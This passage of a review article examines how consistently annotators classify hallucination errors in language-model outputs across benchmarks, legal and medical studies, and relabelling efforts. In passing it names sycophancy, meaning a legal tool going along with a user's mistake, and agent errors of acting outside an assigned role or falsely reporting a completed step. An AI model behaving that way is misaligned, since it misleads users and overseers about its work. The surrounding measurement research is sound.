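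The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. About 43% of the responses contained an error in the final data, and if both annotators marked errors at roughly that rate, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. Niu and colleagues do not separately report agreement on error type. These results come from the original annotation, which other researchers have since revisited.

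Without an agreement figure for type, we can't know how consistently annotators distinguished "evident" from "subtle" conflicts. The example that Niu and colleagues use to introduce the dataset suggests that the distinction was not obvious. The source passage says that 3D ultrasound scans are best done between 20 and 32 weeks "to get good pictures", and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". RAGTruth labels this an evident conflict, and the numbers do conflict. But the model also replaced "good" with "best", and RAGTruth's definition of subtle conflict includes replacing a term with one that has different implications.

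To get difficult cases, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from 660 summaries by ten models, choosing summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Most of their 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. At least two annotators, and usually three, labelled each summary. They could call a span "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". A benign span isn't in the source, but common sense or general knowledge supports it. A span is questionable if its classification "may differ depending on whom you ask".

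Agreement depended heavily on which labels counted. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that an annotator had used in it, and then calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

- Alpha was 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels alone.
- It was 0.679 when they treated benign cases as consistent.
- It was 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third option.

The label "questionable" reflects real ambiguity in the material, but agreement on it is awkward to measure because an annotator who chooses it is predicting that other people will disagree. If one annotator is sure that a span is a hallucination and another is sure that it isn't, the span is questionable by definition, but neither has used the label, so alpha treats their answers as a disagreement. Bao and colleagues take the drop to 0.58 as evidence that borderline cases are highly subjective and need their own labels.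 They also say that the field needs a better taxonomy.

Even 0.58 probably overstates independent agreement. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements and could keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement before the discussion could be as low as 0, and the published figures appear to come from after it. The figures also measure agreement on how serious an error is, not on which kind it is. Bao and colleagues divide unwanted errors into intrinsic and extrinsic ones but do not report how well annotators agreed on that division.

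### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent benchmarks often report higher agreement. The clearest case is *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), which has 4,000 Arabic questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, with answers from a single model. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 on five broad error types and 0.80 on 22 narrow ones. The broad types are factual contradiction, context inconsistency, logical inconsistency, fabrication, and nonsensical or irrelevant answers.

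The kappa of 0.80 on 22 types compares experts' labels with the judgements of reviewers who could see those labels. Four experts, one for each subject, labelled the answers first. Two trained research assistants who had played no part in that stage then reviewed the annotated records. A reviewer can accept a label that seems defensible even if they would have chosen a different one themselves, so this procedure probably raises agreement most where two labels are both reasonable. The same kappa would be strong evidence that fine distinctions are workable if two people had reached it by working separately.

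Errors that fit two types are easy to find. One question asks which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly named Surah al-Hajj but gave verses 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. Bekhouche and colleagues label this a numeric error, which comes under factual contradiction. It also fits their definition of "citation mismatch", linking a claim to the wrong verse or source, which comes under context inconsistency. An annotator who had not seen the expert's label could therefore disagree with it even about the broad type.

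Bekhouche and colleagues name four narrow types that need more detailed judgement: unsupported claims, citation mismatches, wrong source attributions and over-specific additions. All four belong to context inconsistency, the broad type closest to misgrounding. If annotators confuse these four only with each other, kappa for the broad types will not fall. Context inconsistency made up 27% of the erroneous spans overall but 61% of those about Islamic knowledge, where answers often cite scripture. A kappa for that subject alone would be more informative about misgrounding than the overall figure.

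*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher kappas, from 0.94 to 0.98, but only for detection. The paper describes a competition for systems that detect errors in Arabic answers. Two annotators labelled responses from 17 models to the 827 questions in the dataset *HalluScore* (2026) as hallucinated or not hallucinated, using verified answers and supporting evidence for comparison. Kappa was calculated separately for each model. The appendix that reports these kappas also repeats the values of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80 from HalluTruthQA-4K, so a reader could easily mistake the higher range for agreement on error types.

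One sample from the competition data shows that an error can be easy to detect but hard to classify. The model was asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answered 1945. According to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus that year. With that reference, an annotator can see that the model accepted a false premise, and the sample is labelled as a hallucination. But the year is right and the false detail was in the question, so none of the four categories (fabrication, misgrounding, context misreading and outdated fact) fits well.

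#### Errors that researchers planted

Several benchmarks contain errors that researchers added on purpose. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 change true sentences from biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. For each language, two native speakers with 45 minutes of training saw the original and altered sentences side by side. They labelled each pair as an entity error, a relation error or a sentence-level error, or gave it a zero if it had bad grammar or no error. Kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish.

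The three error types come from FavaBench, where agreement was much weaker. One likely reason for the difference is that HalluVerse25's annotators didn't have to look for the error or find out what was true. In one pair, the tide of the war turned "against Japan" in the original and "with Japan" in the altered version, which is a relation error. Another pair replaces a mention of a man's two wives with a Nobel Prize for Physics, which is a sentence-level error. Annotators can choose these labels by comparing the wording. The labels describe how much of a sentence changed and don't distinguish an invented fact from an outdated one.

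A later benchmark from the same group, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), applies the same method to question answering and dialogue summaries in four languages. Its kappas range from 0.74 for Hindi to 0.83 for English. In both benchmarks, kappa measures agreement on whether there is an error as well as on its type, because "no error" is one of the labels.

Researchers can also show annotators the intended type and ask whether it fits. Xu and colleagues did this for the test set of their 11-category scheme, acting as annotators themselves. Two of them judged each planted error and agreed on 80.56% of items. Only 66.37% of the items met both the definition of their intended category and the team's other criteria. The researchers edited many of the rest until they qualified. This is sensible for building clean test data, but it removes the cases that would test whether the categories are distinct.

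*HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, sorts errors into 12 types. Three annotators each checked the existing labels of 100 samples and judged 80%, 80% and 76% of them correct. They usually agreed that a span was wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type of error. This too was a check of existing labels, so it shows that the annotators found most of the labels acceptable, but not that they would have chosen those labels themselves.

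#### Agents and crowd workers

Classifying errors is also harder than detecting them when models work as agents, which take many steps and use tools such as web search. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 693 agent runs. Annotators with graduate-level training in AI agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run had gone wrong, 81.9% on which of five categories the error belonged to and 77.9% on which step caused it. The first figure is so high because annotators only had to compare the run's final answer with a known correct one. For the category and the step, they checked suggestions drafted by language models, which probably raised agreement there too.

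AgentHallu has five categories of error: planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use. Agreement on category was 92.2% for tasks that tested tool use but only about 74% for science questions and general assistant tasks. A missing or malformed tool call is visible in the log, whereas a false statement in an early step could count as bad planning or bad reasoning. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which compared a model's labels with people's, also found that errors in agents' work were harder to classify than to detect.

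Results can be far worse when annotators get less training and help. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short machine-written highlights of hotels. Two workers labelled each highlight, choosing between information that was missing from the hotel's description, information taken out of context and information that contradicted the description. The researchers ran three pilot studies first and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% of the workers passed. One of the checks included a claim that a Dubai hotel had a view across the Hudson River.

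F1 for overlapping spans was 0.34 for hotels with long descriptions and 0.28 for those with short ones. When the type also had to match, F1 fell to 0.20 and 0.11. So when two workers marked the same text, they gave it the same type about 59% of the time for long descriptions and 37% for short ones. Labels assigned at random, in proportion to how often each type appeared, would match about 38% of the time, so agreement on type for short descriptions was essentially no better than chance. The low agreement probably reflects careless work more than bad categories, because when in-house experts examined a sample of the marked spans, slightly over half contained no error.

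In a small student project, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar labelled 608 responses from a small Llama model for the presence and type of error, using eight types. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a statistic designed mainly for numerical ratings. The same labels gave 0.605 for a single annotator and 0.821 for the average of all three. The higher figure describes the reliability of a pooled judgement, much like FRANK's 0.86. The students don't give separate figures for detection and type, but they report that some types were hard to tell apart in borderline cases.

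### The figures together

The table gives percentages where the researchers did not report a chance-corrected statistic. "Combined" means that one figure covers both detection and type.

| Source and benchmark | Error categories | Annotators | Unit labelled | Detection | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, FRANK | 7 and "other" | 3 trained crowd workers | Sentence | κ 0.58 (crowd majority against one expert: 0.86) | κ 0.39 |
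| Mishra and colleagues, FavaBench | 6 | 2 trained students | Sentence | 75.1% | 60.3% |
| Niu and colleagues, RAGTruth | 4 | 2 professional annotators | Response and span | 91.8% of responses, 78.8% of spans | Not reported separately |
| Bao and colleagues, FaithBench | 3 grades of severity | 2 or 3, mostly experts, with discussion | Summary | α 0.748, 0.679 or 0.58, depending on the labels | Not reported |
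| Abdaljalil and colleagues, HalluVerse25 | 3 | 2 trained native speakers | Altered sentence beside the original | Combined: κ 0.72 to 0.81 | Combined |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | 3 | Trained annotators | Altered text beside the original | Combined: κ 0.74 to 0.83 | Combined |
| Xu and colleagues, HAD | 11 | 2 of the researchers | Planted error with its intended type | Not reported | 80.56% on whether it met the criteria |
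| Schmidtová and colleagues, hotel highlights | 3 | 2 crowd workers | Span | F1 0.34 and 0.28 | F1 0.20 and 0.11 for span and type |
| Liu and colleagues, AgentHallu | 5 | Graduate-level annotators | Agent's run | 98.9% | 81.9% |
| *HalluScope* | 12 | 3, checking existing labels | Sample with marked spans | Combined: 76 to 80% judged correct | Combined |
| Bekhouche and colleagues, HalluTruthQA-4K | 5 broad, 22 narrow | 1 expert, then a reviewer | Response for detection, span for type | κ 0.92 | κ 0.86 broad, 0.80 narrow |
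| Alansari and colleagues, HalluScoring | None | 2 annotators | Response | κ 0.94 to 0.98 | Not applicable |
| Česnik and colleagues | 8 | 3 students | Response | Combined: intraclass correlation 0.605 | Combined |

Only FRANK and HalluTruthQA-4K clearly report a kappa for typing alone on errors that models actually made, not planted ones. The two differ in language, task, categories and annotators, so the gap between FRANK's 0.39 and HalluTruthQA-4K's 0.86 can't be attributed to any one of these. But FRANK is the better test of whether independent people choose the same category, even though its models are long obsolete, because its workers chose labels without seeing anyone else's, while HalluTruthQA-4K's reviewers saw existing labels. FavaBench's 60.3% agreement suggests a similar level to FRANK's on chatbot answers.

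FRANK and HalluTruthQA-4K also only partly cover the four recurring categories. FRANK's annotators never had to consider whether a cited source supported a claim. HalluTruthQA-4K has types for invented sources and mismatched citations, but outdated facts and dates that were never right would probably both count as date or temporal errors.

### Evaluations that report no agreement

The published figures may also be better than typical ones. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published in major language-processing conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024, and found that 27 reported no agreement figure. Using common thresholds, the survey team classed agreement as high in 20 of the others, medium in 15 and low in only 2.

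It is suspicious that so few results are low when trained annotators can get agreement of only 0.39 on this task. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers with poor agreement may have left it out, partly because reviewers tend to hold a low figure against a paper. If so, published results overrepresent high agreement. A team that gets 0.3 may also merge its categories or revise its guidelines until agreement improves.

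The survey can't show how strong this selection is. Of the 27 evaluations without an agreement figure, one had a single annotator and seven didn't state how many they had, so these eight may not have been able to report one. The other 19 could have reported agreement but didn't. The share of low results would be 2 in 56 (about 4%) if none of those 19 had low agreement, and 21 in 56 (about 38%) if all of them did.

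Some evaluations leave out agreement figures through carelessness rather than to hide bad ones. More than half of the evaluations surveyed didn't report what annotators were paid, and about two-thirds described no quality checks. The survey covers every kind of human evaluation of hallucination, including many with only one category or a yes-or-no label, and it doesn't count agreement on error types separately. Classifying errors is harder than detecting them, so the pressure to leave out a low figure is probably greater for classification.

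Schmidtová and colleagues argue that low agreement is worth publishing because it can reflect real ambiguity in the task as well as poor work. They ask reviewers not to reject papers for low agreement if the researchers took proper care. Three of them had already published results like this in the hotel study, which reported the F1 of 0.11 and the 24% pass rate and concluded that crowd workers were unsuitable for the task.

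## Agreement among experts in law, medicine and research

Crowd workers and students did much of the labelling for general benchmarks. They can check a summary against an article, but they may not notice that a legal answer relies on an overruled case or that a definition in optics names the wrong physical process. Experts are more likely to notice such errors, so they might also agree more often on the kind of error. Agreement in expert studies is often higher than FRANK's kappa of 0.39 for error type, but most of the expert figures measure agreement on something else, and several expert taxonomies have no agreement figure.

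### Lawyers grading legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the cleanest of these tests. Three labellers with legal expertise split the tools' answers among them, and a fourth then regraded a random sample of 48 covering every tool and type of question. The fourth labeller had not seen the first labels or discussed the work with the other three, and knew the criteria only from the written instructions. This labeller couldn't have picked up unwritten habits from the others, so the result is good evidence about the instructions themselves.

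The two sets of labels matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and kappa was 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 37%, and the approximate standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about 0.61 to 0.93. The true kappa could be below the 0.67 that computational linguists want for even tentative conclusions, or well above the 0.8 that they call good.

Both figures measure agreement on three outcomes: correct, incomplete and hallucinated. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded, so two labellers can agree on the outcome and disagree about the error. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule from the case *Arturo D.* that let police search a car without a warrant if the driver had no identification. It cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned that rule. A labeller who reads the answer as a statement of current law will call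 it incorrect. Another might accept it as a true description of *Arturo D.* and call it misgrounded, because *Lopez* does not support the rule. Both would record the answer as hallucinated. If both labellers had put 12 of the 48 answers under that outcome, they could have disagreed about the error in all 12 without changing the kappa of 0.77. Magesh and colleagues give no separate figure for misgrounding.

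Some of the agreement probably comes from rules that settle awkward cases. Several questions had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels. The instructions count a reply as a refusal if the tool said it could not provide any information, but as correct if it said it could not find any. Few people would make this distinction without instructions, but it is easy to follow. Questions about citation format have a similarly strict rule, and a missing court or a year that is off by one makes the answer incorrect. Magesh and colleagues included slightly more of these questions in the sample because the format is technical, but the strict rule may have made them easier to grade consistently.

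When the team later added Westlaw's tool to the study, it rechecked every hallucination label, and the accuracy rate for Ask Practical Law AI rose only from 19% to 20%. This supports the study's main results, but it is weaker evidence that the individual labels are reliable, because labels can change in both directions without changing the rate.

### The causes of legal errors

Magesh and colleagues also sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause, comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Each tool's percentages can add up to more than 100 because one answer can have several causes.

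| Cause | Meaning | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | The tool did not find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | The answer relies on a document that does not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | The model drew a wrong conclusion from the text or made a simple factual mistake | 28% | 61% | 49% |
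| Sycophancy | The model went along with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The paper reports no agreement figure for these labels, and its examples suggest that the first two, naive retrieval and inapplicable authority, would be hard to separate. In an example of naive retrieval, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" and relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. In an example of inapplicable authority, the same tool was asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule and described a case about tax court deadlines. But the source on moral turpitude was also inapplicable, and a better search would presumably not have returned the tax case. One annotator might apply both labels to each answer, while another might apply only one.

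The researchers acknowledge that, in the tax case, they could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model ignored it. The difference between Westlaw's 61% and Lexis+ AI's 28% for reasoning errors would probably remain if labellers disagreed on some cases, but smaller differences, such as 38% against 34% for inapplicable authority, might not.

### Nine error types in explanations of Vietnamese law

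Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, reports a similar kappa for a much longer list of labels. Le gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 60 articles of Vietnamese criminal, civil and land law and asked them to explain each article in simple terms and give a practical example. Each model did this twice per article, producing 480 outputs.

Five law students labelled the errors, using nine types that Le had refined with legal experts at Hanoi Open University:

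- Four types cover what the explanation leaves out or gets wrong: a missing core element, a missing exception, invented information and a misinterpreted legal term.
- Three cover oversimplification, failure to use another article that the law refers to, and internal contradiction.
- Two cover examples that don't match the law or that draw the wrong legal conclusion.

Two students independently labelled each output. Kappa was 0.72 before the group met to resolve disagreements. This is well inside the confidence interval for Magesh and colleagues' 0.77, so there is no sign that using nine labels instead of three reduced agreement. If the kappa measures what it seems to, it is the best published result for independent annotators sorting real model errors into detailed types.

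It is unclear what the kappa of 0.72 measures. The students found 594 errors in the 480 outputs, and some outputs had none, so others must have had several. Cohen's kappa needs one label per item, and Le doesn't explain how the calculation handled outputs with more than one error. It may have treated each error type as a separate yes-or-no decision for each output. That would make 4,320 decisions, with "yes" the answer for about 14% of them. A kappa of 0.72 would then mean about 93% agreement, and each student would have found roughly three-quarters of the errors that the other found and given them the same type. That would be an excellent result, since it covers both detecting errors and classifying them. But if the calculation used only the main error in each output, it would leave out many of the labels, and if it used only the presence of an error, it would not measure agreement on type.

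The students' independence is also uncertain. Le mentions "rigorous training" but does not describe its content or length. The same five students also rated the outputs for legal accuracy and discussed any large differences in those ratings. If the accuracy ratings came first, as the order of the study's two phases suggests, some students had already discussed what was wrong with an output before labelling its errors.

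The types look easy to confuse. For example, an explanation that leaves out an exception to an inheritance rule could count as either a missing exception or oversimplification, which Le defines as losing critical legal nuance. But the students had the article as their single reference, so they did not have to choose between a cited source, a supplied text and the current state of the law. The scheme also has no type for misgrounding or outdated facts, two of the hardest categories to place. One of the nine types, failure to use another article, never occurred in the final data, so the students were in effect choosing among eight.

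The same students' accuracy ratings conflict with their error labels. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average accuracy, 4.71 out of 5, but also the most errors, 196. Grok-1 had the fewest errors, 89, but scored only 4.39. Le thinks high scores on the simpler parts of an article hid serious mistakes on the harder parts. The scoring may also explain some of the difference, since example quality made up only a tenth of the accuracy score, while invalid examples accounted for two of the nine error types. Reliable labels alone would not make an error count a good measure of a model's accuracy.

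### Expert taxonomies without a reliability test

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) found in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* that experts can notice errors that other people miss. Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a retrieval system built on a small open model answered them. The scientists then described what was wrong with each answer, and so did a specialist in language processing who had developed the system.

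The scientists and the developer started without a fixed list of labels and produced 49 codes. Both sides produced only 20 of these, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. One answer described the testing of a microphone array but omitted the main early test. The developer and a scientist both noted that crucial information was missing, but the scientist also coded a chronological error, because the missing test came first and had produced most of the lessons for improving the array.

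The team merged the codes in three two-hour meetings. The final schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. The 49 codes show how much the list of categories depends on who writes it, but they don't measure reliability, because people who invent their own labels will use different ones.

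Ten other scientists, from NASA's Langley Research Center, then judged answers about their own papers, first in free comments and then using 34 questions based on the schema. This phase could not measure agreement between them, because each scientist judged different answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report that all seven categories came up again in the free comments, and take this as a sign that expert feedback is consistent. But the team coded the comments itself, using its existing codes where they fitted, so it was likely to find the same categories again.

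The ten scientists' knowledge helped most with technical content. One rejected a fluent explanation of diffractive optics because it listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle they work by. But only one scientist mentioned invented citation details before seeing the list. After seeing it, eight did according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. The scientists therefore looked for fabricated citations mainly because the list prompted them to, rather than because of their expertise.

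Some of the schema's distinctions would be very hard for independent annotators to apply consistently. "Reference confusion", a kind of incorrect answer, means mixing up sources and their content. "Source confusion", a kind of poor synthesis, means attributing information to the wrong paper. Both are close to misgrounding, and an answer that credits one paper with another's method seems to fit either definition.

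#### The cost of expert labels

Expert labelling is expensive, which limits both the number of examples and the detail of the labels. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, studied models that wrote the next paragraph of a legal document from the preceding text and excerpts of the cases to cite. They call any difference from the human-written paragraph a "gap", since two lawyers can make the same argument in different ways. Their taxonomy has ten detailed categories, but they could not afford enough legal professionals to label them all. Instead they labelled 40 examples with three broader kinds of gap, or with none:

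- An intrinsic gap is a failure to follow the instructions or the earlier text, such as repetition or the wrong citation format.
- A target mismatch is an acceptable paragraph that uses the citations differently from the human-written one.
- A citation content mismatch is a failure to reflect the cited cases faithfully.

The broader labels don't separate fabrication from misgrounding, which is the distinction that matters most here. "Citation content mismatch" includes both nonexistent citations (fabrication) and false claims about real cases (misgrounding). The project's legal expert was a law professor who also co-wrote the paper, and the main text gives no agreement figure. Yet the team used these 40 examples to build and test automatic detectors, and it estimated from one detector's results that about 80% of the paragraphs from two models contained hallucinations.

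Hou and colleagues also point out that even experienced lawyers disagree. Supreme Court justices often interpret the same law differently, as the separate opinions in *Dobbs* show. If a model's claim depends on a disputed reading of a case, two lawyers' knowledge of the law may lead them to disagree about whether the claim is an error.

#### One coder and a borrowed taxonomy

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) cannot measure agreement because it used a single annotator. The three researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about a collection of up to 300 documents on the campaign to ban TikTok in the United States. One of them checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence, using a published taxonomy of hallucinations, and found about 36 errors in 12 of the responses.

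Almost all of these errors were classified as "miscellaneous". The taxonomy had categories for errors such as wrong numbers and dates, but the models mostly made unsupported claims about what a document was for, or turned someone's opinion into a statement of fact. In one case, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an undisputed claim about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. It resembles the Westlaw error about Second Life, in which the tool attributed the defendant's announcement to a court.

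A second annotator would not have fixed this problem, because two people who put nearly every error under "miscellaneous" would agree almost all the time and learn very little about the errors. The researchers suggest adding categories for unsupported descriptions of sources and for lost attribution. These fit the errors much better, but they were based on the same small set of errors, so someone would need to test them on other responses.

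### Medical errors

Results vary more across medical studies. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a language model rewrote psychiatrists' notes, and the researchers sorted its clinically relevant errors into five types: clinical misinterpretation, wrong attribution, distorted content, misused abbreviations or terms, and faulty structure or syntax. Krippendorff's alpha for three raters was 0.64, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. This measures agreement on identifying errors, so it doesn't show whether the raters agreed on each error's type.

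*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) measured agreement on error type. Seven annotators with medical degrees or advanced clinical training independently labelled the type and clinical risk of errors in models' answers about 20 case reports. The researchers measured how much the labels overlapped, using an index similar to the Jaccard index. The index suits answers that contain several kinds of error, but it does not correct for chance, so the result is not comparable with the kappas from legal studies.

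The highest agreement figures in medicine are for errors in hospital radiology reports, not in text from a language model. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists checked reports from two centres. Kappa for whether a report contained an error was 0.78 at one centre and 0.85 at the other. For individual error categories, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Usually, people agree less on the type of an error than on its presence. The pattern may be reversed here partly because the category figures cover only reports that the radiologists had eventually agreed contained an error. Still, the figures show that experts can reach very high agreement on error categories for some kinds of material.

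Other radiologists agreed far less on a similar task. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* compared 12 radiologists who looked for errors in reports, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Seniority did not guarantee agreement, since the lowest value was for two attending physicians, who are fully qualified, and the highest was for an attending physician and a resident, who is still in training.

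### Expertise or easier labels

One explanation for the higher figures in expert studies is that experts see distinctions that other people miss. Some support for this comes from the scientists who judged answers about their own papers and recognised errors that only a specialist would notice. But there is much less evidence that expertise helps two people choose the same category of error once both know what is wrong than that it helps them detect the error.

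The other explanation is that experts often had fewer labels, clearer references or shared training. Annotators without special expertise do just as well under such conditions. In Abdaljalil and colleagues' study, native speakers who could compare altered sentences with the originals reached kappas similar to those in the legal studies. Alansari and colleagues' annotators, who had verified answers to check against, agreed even more closely, although they also had to separate confident false claims from wrong answers that expressed uncertainty.

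Expertise does not ensure agreement without such conditions, as the 12 radiologists show. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, two expert reviewers rated machine-written rehabilitation reports and reached a weighted kappa of only 0.35. This result also suggests that expertise is not enough, but the comparison is weaker because ratings of quality are more subjective than error types.

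The second explanation, shared training, therefore fits the published figures better, though it can't explain all of them. Magesh and colleagues' fourth labeller worked only from written instructions, so the small number of outcomes more likely explains that labeller's agreement. Le's nine types are the best evidence that experts can also apply a long list of error types consistently, but the argument would change if the 0.72 covered every label in every output.

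None of these studies had experts and trained non-experts classify the same errors using the same definitions. A fair comparison would also give both groups the evidence needed to classify each error, such as the cited case and a note that a later court had overruled it. If the non-experts then agreed with each other as often as the experts did, expertise would matter mainly for finding that evidence, and a team could reserve its experts for detecting errors.

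## Second annotations and model judges

When two annotators label the same error differently, one of them may have been careless, the rules may be unclear enough that careful people interpret them differently, or the error may have no single right label. Better checking reduces carelessness and better definitions help with unclear rules, but neither helps if two labels are equally correct. A kappa from two annotators doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement. Better evidence comes from studies in which many people marked the same text, a second team relabelled a finished benchmark, or a language model did the labelling.

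### Many annotators on the same answers

With only two or three annotators, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from one person's carelessness or a real division of opinion. Even five may be too few. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024) describes SHROOM, a competition for hallucination detection systems, in which five people judged each item and the majority vote became the answer key. If 80% of all possible annotators would call an item a hallucination, five chosen at random would still split three to two about a quarter of the time. The organisers acknowledge that a larger pool might have produced fewer close votes.

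The next competition, Mu-SHROOM, covered 14 languages, and its annotators marked the parts of each answer that were wrong. The organisers kept the disagreements in the answer key and asked competitors to predict both soft and hard labels. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains that text received a soft label if at least one annotator marked it, and a hard label if more than half did.

Belikova and Rykov analysed the English test set, which has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marked spans, about 11 per answer. They compared annotators in pairs, leaving out pairs in which both people marked exactly the same text or one marked nothing. In 22.3% of the remaining 6,280 pairs, both people marked the same number of passages in the same places, but one marked more text than the other. These differences probably come from unclear rules, since a careful annotator could mark either a wrong word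 or the whole phrase around it. The other pairs differed in larger ways, such as marking passages that only partly overlapped.

Belikova and Rykov also scored each annotator against the majority of the others. F1 was 0.29 for exact span matches and 0.65 for shared characters. The exact score is low partly because the majority version contains every character that more than half of the other annotators marked, so its spans can differ from every span that an annotator actually marked. When they compared each annotator with all the text that anyone else had marked, exact F1 fell to 0.07 and character F1 to 0.57.

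Another proposed measure, Span Coverage F1, gives full credit to a span that lies anywhere inside a reference span. The score rises from 0.41 when the reference is the majority's marks to 0.75 when it is everyone's marks combined. But marking a single character inside each reference span would earn a perfect score while covering only about 3% of the text. The measure therefore shows whether people mark the same place, but gives little evidence of whether they see the same mistake there.

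Mu-SHROOM has no error types, but disagreement about spans can lead to disagreement about types, because the marked words often determine the type. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903". She won the physics prize that year and the chemistry prize in 1911. Someone who marks "Chemistry" will probably choose FRANK's category for a wrong entity, while someone who marks "1903" will choose wrong circumstance, which covers dates. Either correction makes the sentence true, so careful annotators can disagree, and the sentence has no single right label unless the definitions specify which correction to prefer.

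Researchers also have to decide which spans refer to the same error before they can calculate kappa for type. If they require exact boundaries, they will discard many pairs in which both annotators noticed the same problem. If they accept any overlap, a third annotator who marked the whole phrase about Curie would match both of the others, and the labels being compared might describe two different mistakes.

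### The relabelling of RAGTruth

RAGTruth's original annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, but a later review changed the labels of more than half the test answers. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 2,675 answers and flag those where it disagreed with the original labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged answer independently and settled their differences by discussion. The review changed 1,546 answers, including 676 that the original annotators had marked free of error, and added 3,540 spans.

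About a quarter of the test answers therefore went from having no marked error to having at least one. Two annotators can agree that an answer has no errors because both missed the same one, and that would count as agreement in the original figure.

Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. In one source text, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the plaintiff was "Joe Doe", which the model changed to "John Doe". Both are conflicts with the text under RAGTruth's definitions. Yu and colleagues class 900 of the added spans as numerical or logical inconsistencies and 286 as interference from the model's prior knowledge. Together these are about a third of the total, and most are probably errors that the original annotators missed.

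More than half of the added spans are either unsupported generalisations (1,367) or inferences stated as fact (621), and the standard matters more for these two groups. In one example, the source said that Turkey was the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it "a common route". Many readers would accept this, but Yu and colleagues count it as baseless because they reject any statement that the supplied text doesn't support, even a true one. RAGTruth already had a category for subtle baseless information, so they seem to have applied an existing definition more strictly.

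These two groups also contain clear mistakes. One source discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, and the model reversed part of the source's reasoning and presented tentative points as settled. Corrected mistakes therefore probably make up more than a third, but the published categories don't allow an exact count.

The procedure also gave the model a lot of influence. The researchers kept the original labels wherever the model's output matched them, after checking a random 70 of these answers and finding over 98% accuracy. Errors that both the model and the original annotators missed would mostly have stayed in the data. The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of answers the model flagged and as the number that differ from the original labels. Taken literally, this means that the reviewers changed at least part of the original labeling for every flagged answer.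 The model may have found something wrong every time, but the reviewers also knew that it had flagged every answer they were reviewing. They were also developing an error detector that uses the same strict standard, and they then tested it on the new labels.

An earlier relabelling supports the view that many errors were missed. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. But the two projects may have used different standards for what counts as an error. Yu and colleagues' detector caught 89% of the question-answering responses and 83% of the summaries that they had labelled as erroneous, but 72% of the erroneous responses in RAGTruth++, which contains only those two tasks. The RAGTruth++ annotators may have been even stricter than Yu and colleagues, although the 408 answers may also have been harder for the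 detector.

### A model judge compared with people

A model that labels other models' errors is often called a judge. *Beyond Final Answers* compares one with human reviewers on 225 runs by teams of agents, which were working on simulated industrial tasks such as checking a chiller's sensors. The judge and one person each decided whether a run contained a hallucination and chose one or more of five types:

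- Scope errors, where an agent acts outside its assigned role.
- Procedural errors, where it skips a required step or falsely reports completing one.
- Factual errors, where it contradicts the data.
- Logical errors, where its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.
- Referential errors, where it refers to something that doesn't appear earlier in the run.

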